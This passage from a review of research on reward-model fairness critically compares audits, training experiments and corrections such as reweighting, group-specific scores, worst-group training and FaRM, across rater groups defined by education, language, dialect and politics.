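Li and colleagues' audit makes a rough comparison possible, because two of their reward models share a base model and two others share their preference labels:

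| | RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b | GRM-Llama3.2-3B and GRM-gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| What the two models share | Base model | Preference labels |
| Education gap (points) | 3.5 and 5.5 | 5.7 and 2.5 |
| English proficiency gap | 11.1 and 6.6 | 7.4 and 10.4 |
| Religion gap | 14.9 and 9.9 | 12.7 and 7.8 |
| Average difference across nine characteristics | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Li and colleagues cite the first pair as evidence that the choice of preference data affects fairness. But the second pair, trained on the same labels, differ by about as much. This is weak evidence, because there is only one pair of each kind, the gaps contain a lot of random error, and the two GRM models also differ in size. It is consistent, though, with Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models from the GRM family differed strikingly by base model even after training on more than 630,000 labels. They suggest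 that this family may keep more of the base model's values because its training method preserves the model's ability to generate text.

### Matching the opinions of survey respondents

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with people's opinions instead of their choices between responses. Most of the comparison uses OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from American opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer, and converted the scores into probabilities. For answers with a natural order, such as "a very good thing" to "a very bad thing", the match with a group is

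alignment = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1),

averaged over all questions. The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

The reward models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. They matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well and people with extreme political views relatively badly. Elle reports that the differences between groups were highly significant, but gives practically the same test statistic, 295.7, for both OpinionQA and PRISM, so one of the values may be a copying error.

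Elle tested whether the seven models ranked the groups in the same order by calculating rank correlations between them, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.91 for income groups, but only 0.42 for education groups and 0.45 for regions. The models therefore agreed only moderately on education and region, the two characteristics in the main finding. A developer could not safely assume that another reward model would favour the same education group.

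Survey respondents all answer the same question, so different prompts are not a problem here. Random answers are still a problem, but their effect is the opposite of the one in Li and colleagues' audit. Suppose a question has four ordered answers and a reward model gives each a probability of 25 percent. A group whose answers split 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent has an alignment of 0.63 with the model. If a fifth of this group answered at random, the split would be 61, 21, 13 and 5 percent, and the alignment would rise to 0.71.

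A reward model whose scores are close together will match a divided group better than a united one, even if both groups favour the same answer. The gaps between scores depend partly on the scale of a model's rewards, which varies between models. This effect of close scores could explain why the models matched people with extreme political views badly, since those people probably agree with one another more than moderates do. It could also explain some of the education result if less educated respondents were more divided or answered less carefully. Researchers could check by repeating the analysis with an artificial model that gives every answer the same score. If the groups ranked in much the same order, the original ranking would be weak evidence of the reward models' opinions.

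The base model is another possible cause. The income ranking holds across the seven reward models, which did not all have the same base model, so it is unlikely to come from the quirks of a single base model. But developers train most base models on similar text, so the models could have picked up similar opinions from it.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person, such as their age, income or education, to the question. This rarely brought the scores closer to the opinions of the group described, and most models did better without the description. A user of a public reward model probably can't recover a group's preferences just by naming the group.

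On education, Elle found a closer match with less educated people, while Li and colleagues found little difference beyond what chance could explain. These results may not conflict, because the studies had no reward model in common, and a person's opinion on immigration differs from their choice between two explanations of compound interest. Together, the studies give no good reason to think that reward models in general favour either more or less educated people.

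### Scoring texts written in a group's name

In a second audit, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, in no more than 50 words. The questions came from a set of 710 debate topics, such as whether to legalise internet gambling. A reward model then scored the answers. These are some of the average scores:

| Group that the language model imitated | Average score |
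|---|---|
| Advanced English | −4.84 |
| Native speaker | −5.08 |
| Basic English | −5.38 |
| Completed secondary school | −4.92 |
| Graduate or professional degree | −5.12 |
| Vocational education | −5.32 |

The scores differed significantly by English proficiency (p = 0.003) and, less clearly, by education (p = 0.03). The imitated secondary school leavers scored higher than the imitated graduates, so scores did not simply rise with education.

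Every group answered the same questions, so different prompts can't explain the differences in scores. Careless human choices can't either, because the audit didn't use any. But GPT-4o wrote all the answers, including those meant to come from people with basic English. It may have imitated them by writing clumsily or making simpler arguments, and any reward model that values good writing would then score those answers lower. The audit measures how a reward model scores GPT-4o's idea of a group, which may be a stereotype. Li and colleagues describe the results as reward models inheriting bias from uneven training data, but they never varied the data to test this.

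Li and colleagues also checked real texts by having a reward model score statements on civic issues from organisations in several countries. Average scores ranged from 0.65 for Australia to 2.24 for Italy. They take this to confirm that reward models have geographic preferences. Yet the Canadian statements had the second-lowest average, 0.70, whereas North Americans had been among the highest-scoring groups when language models wrote answers imitating them. The organisations also wrote about different things, so the check doesn't hold content constant.

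### Dialect and academic fields

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) looked for bias against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. According to Li and colleagues, the study covered 17 reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters and used synthetic texts. Elle cites it as showing that reward models are biased by dialect.

Researchers can express the same content in two dialects using synthetic texts. If a reward model then scores one version lower, the difference cannot come from different prompts or from careless choices by one group of raters in the audit. Dialect is therefore a better subject for an audit than imitated opinions, provided that the rewritten texts are natural and keep their meaning.

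A lower score would still not establish its cause. The base model's training data may have contained little African American Language, or may have contained it mostly in contexts that people rated poorly. Raters may also have preferred standard English in a chatbot's answers. If Black and white raters did so equally, the labels would show no DIF between the two groups, although the reward model would penalise the dialect.

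Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, defined groups by academic field. They collected 2,000 abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Eight reward models scored each abstract as a response to a prompt that gave the paper's title and asked for an abstract. Song and colleagues assumed that the abstracts were equally good in every field because experts had written them, so a fair model should give each field the same average score.

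All eight models gave significantly different average scores across fields, and each distinguished between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The test statistics imply that the field accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in scores in the least affected model and 18 percent in the most affected. Most of the models also gave higher scores to the same fields, with field averages that correlated above 0.8 with those of Nemotron-4-340B, the largest model.

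These differences are real but are poor evidence of unfairness, because the scores are for responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If a developer added 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, the loss would stay the same. Training on preference labels therefore doesn't determine whether a good answer to a physics prompt scores higher than a good answer to an economics prompt. The extra 5 points would also have no effect on a chatbot under idealised optimisation, because every possible answer to that prompt would receive them. Lower scores for physics abstracts don't necessarily mean that physicists get worse answers.

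Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest. To compare models with different scales, they divided the largest difference between two fields by the model's average score. But the zero point of the scores is also arbitrary, and moving it changes the result. If two fields have averages of 1 and 2, the measure is 67 percent, but adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9 percent without changing any ranking. One model's figure was −112 percent, which is possible only because its average score was negative. The top-ranked model on a standard benchmark had the second-largest differences between fields according to the test statistics, which do not depend on the zero point.

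The study is less direct evidence about raters than the others, because its groups are paper authors and nobody from any field judged the responses. The differences could come from formulas, sentence length or anything else that varies between academic subjects.

### What audits can establish without the training labels

How often a reward model agrees with a group is useful to know when choosing a reward model, whatever caused the agreement. A company building a chatbot for second-language speakers could ask several hundred of them to judge responses to typical prompts, and prefer the reward model that agrees with them most often. It would not need to know who labelled the training data.

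The cause of an agreement gap is much harder to establish. Suppose native speakers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60 percent of the time and second-language speakers 50 percent. A reward model that always scores the longer one slightly higher will have an agreement gap of 10 points on these pairs. It may have learned this preference from native speakers' labels, or its base model may have favoured long answers from the start. The scores, and therefore the gap, could be identical in both cases.

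The absence of a gap in agreement between groups doesn't rule out inheritance either. If one group preferred longer responses and the other preferred shorter ones, and these preferences cancelled out in the pooled labels, the model would agree with both groups equally often, even though each group's labels had changed its scores.

Better audits could narrow down the causes. If large groups judged the same pairs, and some pairs twice, researchers could rule out different prompts as a cause and measure how careless each group was. If they audited reward models trained on the same labels but from different base models, they could estimate how much the base model contributes. Any gap that remained would probably come from the preference labels. But it might reflect a taste that raters from every group shared when they labelled the training data, and that one group in the audit happened to lack.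 To attribute the gap to a particular group's labels, researchers would have to know which raters gave them and retrain the model on a different mix of labels.

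## Training experiments and corrections

The strongest test of inheritance is to train reward models on labels from different groups of raters while keeping the base model, pairs and settings the same. Any difference between the models' scores must then come from the raters or from chance. To estimate how much chance contributes, researchers can split the raters at random and train a model on each half. If models trained on native speakers' and second-language speakers' labels differ no more than the models from the two random halves, there is no sign of inheritance.

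No experiment described below does all of this with preference labels for AI responses, but several do part of it.

### Fairness judgements about online comments

In an early study of content moderation, *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of similar, often abusive comments about different groups, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. Each rater judged 20 pairs, saying whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. They gave their own view and also guessed what the average American would say.

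The table shows each group's odds of accepting different treatment of the two comments, divided by the comparison group's odds:

| Group | Comparison group | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| High school diploma | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
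| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in Republicans' own views. The direction of the age difference in own views is uncertain because Lerner and colleagues describe it the other way round in their text.

The raters' own views may differ because their values differ. Their guesses about the average American's view come closer to a test for DIF, because every rater was estimating the same thing and all groups judged pairs from the same pool. An odds ratio of 0.72 means that on pairs where half of the graduates guessed that the average American would accept different treatment, 42 percent of raters with only a high school diploma guessed the same.

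The researchers then trained classifiers on the guesses of one group at a time. They had to add labels from an earlier dataset that did not record education, so they could compare groups only by gender, race, age and politics. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each of the two answers, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

Training a classifier on a group's labels did not generally give the best predictions of that group's answers. Classifiers trained on white raters' labels predicted non-white raters' answers with 58.4 percent accuracy, compared with 55.6 percent for those trained on non-white raters' labels. There were more white raters, but group size can't fully explain these results. Raters aged 38 or over outnumbered younger ones by about five to one, yet classifiers trained on the younger raters' labels predicted the older raters' answers more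 accurately than those trained on the older raters' labels (62.9 against 59.1 percent).

On a common test set, accuracy differed significantly between classifiers trained on labels from different gender, race and age groups. This is weak evidence of inheritance, because the groups supplied different numbers of labels. The test was also poorly suited to detecting inheritance, because the researchers first readjusted each classifier's cut-off between the two answers to suit the group whose labels it had to predict. This removes any constant difference in how readily two groups accept different treatment, which is the kind of difference the researchers had found among the raters.

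The task also differs from judging AI responses. Raters decided whether two comments deserved the same treatment, not which was better, and the classifiers predicted that answer instead of scoring each comment.

### Policy choices in Brazil

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data that look more like preference labels. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The study trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with a description of each person's age, education, politics and other characteristics. The models then predicted the choices of the other half, and the best, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 77 percent of the time.

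All six models predicted the choices of college-educated participants better than those of others (p < 0.01). The gap remained after retraining on equal numbers of people from each group, so the groups' shares of the training data are unlikely to be the main cause. The numbers of labels may still have been unequal, though, because participants could make different numbers of choices.

Consistency is a more plausible cause, because careless choices would lower a model's accuracy for a group. Asking participants to repeat some choices would show whether some groups choose less consistently than others. People without a college education may also have more varied opinions, which would make their choices harder to predict even if they chose carefully.

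The base models could also be responsible for the education gap, if they had learned more about the political views of educated people from their original training text. BERT, an older and smaller model, did no better than chance after training on the same choices, which suggests that the newer models relied heavily on their original training. Researchers could check by measuring the gap before any training on the choices. If it were already there, the participants' labels could not have caused it.

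The models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the retraining balanced only one characteristic at a time. If college-educated participants were more often liberal, some of the education gap may reflect politics. Either way, the gap isn't evidence of DIF, because participants were choosing the policies they themselves wanted.

### Training on one group at a time

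Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a test of inheritance, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and gave each person five AI responses from a shared pool of 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

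The groups used the scales differently. Men had 0.82 times women's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 1.27 times liberals' odds of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 1.44 times white participants' odds. The German and American participants, who read the responses in different languages, did not differ significantly on any of the five scales. The survey did not ask about education.

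The researchers trained separate language models on each group's ratings, using an equal number of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot directly from pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. They repeated the experiment with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results:

| Groups compared | Participants | Most ratings per group if equal | Difference between the trained models |
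|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | 587 and 208 | 1,040 | Liberal 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness (p = 0.010) |
| White and Black | 748 and 138 | 690 | White 4.6 points higher on emotional awareness (p = 0.001) |
| Women and men | 549 and 510 | 2,550 | Women 3.5 points lower on toxicity (p = 0.002) |

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The gaps were specific to the quality being rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. It is therefore unlikely that one group's ratings were simply better training data overall.

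The design rules out the base model and group size as causes of these gaps, but chance is harder to rule out. If all seven base models were trained on the same two sets of ratings, as seems likely, a chance difference between those sets would appear in all seven results. Repeating the training with random halves of the participants would have shown how large a gap chance alone can produce.

It is also unclear whether the gaps between the models come from real differences in preference between the groups or from differences in how harshly participants rated. The groups' average ratings differed, but a group that rates everything higher need not prefer different responses. Participants rated only five responses each, so few can have rated two responses to the same prompt. Any pair made from these ratings would usually combine two people's opinions, so their harshness would not cancel as it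 does when one person compares both responses.

This is moderately good evidence that changing the group of raters changes what a chatbot learns. It is weaker evidence that a reward model inherits DIF from preference labels, because the experiment used ratings and had no reward model.

### What reward models do with disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues, whose reward models gave disputed and agreed pairs similar score differences, also measured how well those differences could distinguish the two kinds of pair. They used the probability that a pair with strongly opposed preferences has a smaller score difference than an agreed pair, where 0.5 is chance. The results for Bradley-Terry models were all slightly below chance. Models trained on the majority's choices got 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on every individual label got 0.44 and 0.49.

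This appears to conflict with the pooling derivation, which gives a score difference of zero when raters are evenly divided. But the derivation assumes enough labels to learn each pair's true choice rate. These datasets have only a few labels per pair, and the test used new pairs. The models evidently did not learn to recognise which new pairs would divide people. The experiment did not compare groups of raters, so it cannot show whose preferences the scores followed.

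Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters so that each rater's group was known. There were three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed and technical responses respectively. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

A reward model trained on the pooled labels correctly predicted 46.9 percent of test choices. The researchers then sorted the labels into three clusters without using the group names and trained a separate reward model on each. Accuracy rose to 67.9 percent, and the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

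The rise in overall accuracy is too large to be chance. The narrower gap could easily be chance, because the test set contained only a quarter of the raters, or about 80 comparisons per group. All three groups were the same size, although Gopinadh and colleagues describe the result as a majority dominating two minorities. A pooled model that always predicted the more popular response would be right at least half the time, so an accuracy below 50 percent points to a weak model or a small test set as well as conflicting preferences.

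The simulation shows that training a separate model for each group can help when the groups are distinct, fairly consistent and in conflict over style, all conditions the researchers built in. Real second-language speakers might overlap heavily with native speakers, disagree among themselves or miss factual errors, in which case separate models would help less or do harm.

### How corrections change a score

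Developers have several ways to change how a reward model treats groups. In the earlier example, native speakers supply 70 percent of the labels and prefer the accurate response about the debt with log-odds of 1.5. Second-language speakers have log-odds of −0.5. The training methods below lead to very different scores from the same labels:

| Training method | Score of the accurate response minus score of the readable one |
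|---|---|
| Pooled labels | 0.78 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.40 |
| Separate scores for each group | 1.50 and −0.50 |
| Lowest loss for the worst-off group | 0 |
| Strong penalty for unequal scores | Close to 0 |

If second-language speakers chose the readable response because they missed its mistake, every correction in the table makes the result worse for them or for everyone. The corrections are more appropriate when the groups understand both responses but have different preferences.

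### Revising the question

When groups read a question differently, the developer can change it before collecting labels. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three raters how many people out of ten would prefer each response, rather than which they preferred themselves. A rater who likes the accurate response can still report that most people would choose the readable one. The researchers averaged the answers and considered them more reliable than direct votes.

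Asking raters to guess other people's views gives everyone the same thing to estimate, but it may not remove differences between groups. In Lerner and colleagues' study, the education gap was larger when raters guessed the average American's view than when they gave their own. Older raters were less likely than younger ones to accept different treatment themselves, but more likely to think that the average American would. Asking about other people may only replace differences in taste with differences in beliefs about what is popular.

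Asking about qualities separately preserves information that a single choice would lose. In Ali and colleagues' study, 21 percent of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic. But groups still answered differently when the survey defined each quality. Participants aged 51 to 60 had 0.59 times the odds of those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness, which the survey defined as clarity, completeness and relevance. Neither study compared reward models trained with and without the revised question, so it is unknown whether the revision improves the models' scores.

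### Reweighting the groups

Reweighting suits a developer who has recruited too few people from one group, because it makes each of that group's labels count for more. If the two groups in the debt example are weighted equally, the choice rate is (0.818 + 0.378) / 2 = 0.598, and the score difference falls from 0.78 to ln(0.598 / 0.402) = 0.40.

Lerner and colleagues combined the classifiers for different groups by giving each one vote. Compared with a single classifier trained on all labels, the vote was significantly more accurate for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none. But combining classifiers often improves accuracy because their random errors partly cancel. This seems to have happened here, since accuracy rose more for white raters (5.4 points) than for the smaller group of non-white raters (4.0 points), and did not rise at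 all for raters under 38, who were heavily outnumbered. A vote among classifiers trained on random groups would have been a useful comparison.

Reweighting also gives a few people more influence. One of the 24 combinations contained only five raters, and giving their labels more weight would not make those raters more representative. Reweighting also doesn't help if a group's labels are noisy or mistaken, because it gives the noise and mistakes more weight too.

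### Separate parameters for each group

If groups differ in values, a reward model can use separate scores for each group, or shared scores with a few group-specific terms. In the debt example, a chatbot could then give native speakers the accurate response and second-language speakers the readable one. The three-cluster simulation shows how much group-specific scoring can improve predictions under favourable conditions.

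However, the chatbot must use the right scores for each user, and a person's education or first language is a poor guide to individual taste. Sorting people by their past choices, as the simulation does, avoids this problem but requires some choices from each user. Separate scores also preserve a group's mistakes, such as the wrong figure for the debt.

When the label is supposed to measure quality for everyone, a developer could also use group terms to correct for DIF directly, by estimating each group's extra weight on length during training and leaving it out when scoring responses. This correction requires anchor pairs.

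### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training chooses the scores that make the highest loss of any group as low as possible. For a group that chooses the accurate response at rate p, the average loss at score difference d is

L(d) = ln(1 + e^d) − p × d.

With pooled labels, d is 0.78, and the loss is 0.52 for native speakers (p = 0.818) and 0.86 for second-language speakers (p = 0.378). Any positive d raises the loss for second-language speakers above 0.69, and any negative d does the same for native speakers. The higher of the two losses is therefore lowest at d = 0, where both are 0.69, regardless of how many labels come from each group.

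The method keeps a large group from overriding a small one, but it handles careless rating badly. If both groups prefer the accurate response, with log-odds of 1.5 and 0.2, the method sets d to 0.2, the value from the group with the weaker preference. A group that always chose at random would reduce every score difference to zero.

A related method, MaxMin-RLHF (2024), applies the idea to the chatbot and tries to raise the score of the worst-off group. This requires comparing scores between groups, but preference labels don't provide a common zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that work on such objectives has relied on simulated disagreements, so its results may not carry over to real groups of raters.

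### Keeping track of disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on every label instead of the majority's choice. Ali and colleagues found that this lowered toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points for training on majority votes and 4 points for training only on responses that all raters agreed on. Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the responses, so requiring full agreement left very little training data. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all (23 points). Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model represents its raters more accurately. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, keeping every label did not help Bradley-Terry models recognise disputed pairs.

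Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a distribution of rewards. For each response, the model predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation s. The difference between the rewards of responses A and B then has

mean = μ_A − μ_B and variance = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ × s_A × s_B,

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The model counts a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie. If the mean difference is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 1, about 62 percent of raters should prefer A and 10 percent B. With a standard deviation of 3, the figures are 54 and 33 percent, although A's average advantage is the same.

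This model distinguished disputed from agreed pairs with a probability of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted raters' choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66 and 68 percent). A version that predicted the full distribution of helpfulness ratings raised the probability on HelpSteer2 to 0.65 but was slightly less accurate.

These are modest improvements over chance, but they could help developers find pairs that need more labels or a clearer question. When the researchers used such a model to select the 50 most divisive prompts in a chatbot benchmark, 21 involved disagreement about whether to refuse the request. The method can't identify the cause of a disagreement, because a wide distribution could come from two groups with opposite preferences or one group that chooses inconsistently.

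Padmakumar and colleagues instead changed the loss for an ordinary reward model. They had a language model judge each pair ten times and calculated

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5,

which is 1 when the votes are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. The loss becomes

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m).

When the score difference is 1, training pushes the scores apart nearly twice as hard for an agreed pair (m = 1) as for an evenly divided one (m = 0). On 106 prompts with more than one good answer, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of popular opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With so few prompts, the rise could be chance. Repeated judgements by one language model may also reflect its own uncertainty more than disagreement among people, and they contain no information about which groups disagree.

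### Forcing scores to be equal

FaRM, short for Fair Reward Modeling, is the correction that Li and colleagues proposed after their audit. It uses the answers that language models wrote in the name of different groups, and adjusts an existing reward model to lower

(1 − λ) × average squared difference between two groups' scores + λ × squared change in the model's parameters.

The first term pulls the scores of two groups' answers together, and the second keeps the reward model close to its original state. A smaller λ means more pressure towards equal scores. Li and colleagues tried several values and reported the best results on their test data, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is:

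| | Gemma 2B before | Gemma 2B after | Llama 3B before | Llama 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Average squared score difference | 0.53 | 0.08 | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Chat accuracy | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy on harder chats | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Safety accuracy | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning accuracy | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

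The Llama model's errors on reasoning rose from 5.5 to 13.9 percent, though Li and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight. They report that agreement rose for some poorly served groups and fell for some well-served ones, so the smaller agreement gap does not necessarily mean that the worst-served group gained. They also note that with λ = 0, the best solution is to give every response the same score. Such a model would treat all groups alike but could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

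Equal scores are appropriate when the difference between two responses should not matter, such as when they express the same content in two dialects. Otherwise the penalty can erase a real difference. Suppose a developer treats the accurate response about the debt as typical of native speakers and the readable one as typical of second-language speakers. FaRM would pull their scores together even if both groups preferred the accurate response once they knew about the mistake.

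It can also erase a difference in values. If one group wants a grieving user to receive a religious reply and another wants a secular one, scoring the two replies equally hides two strong preferences. In idealised optimisation, responses with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. A chatbot that gave the secular reply nine times as often as the religious one would continue to do so, and neither group's labels would affect the choice.

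*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes constraints on accuracy instead. The basic version requires a reward model to rank pairs correctly about equally often for every group, and lets it use the rater's group as an input. Responses can therefore have different scores, and the same response can score differently for different groups. But this method can also go wrong when some groups choose less consistently than others. If one group chooses at random one time in five, a model that predicted all of that group's real preferences correctly would still match only 90 percent of its labels. Requiring equal accuracy could then force the model to make unnecessary mistakes about the group that chose more carefully.
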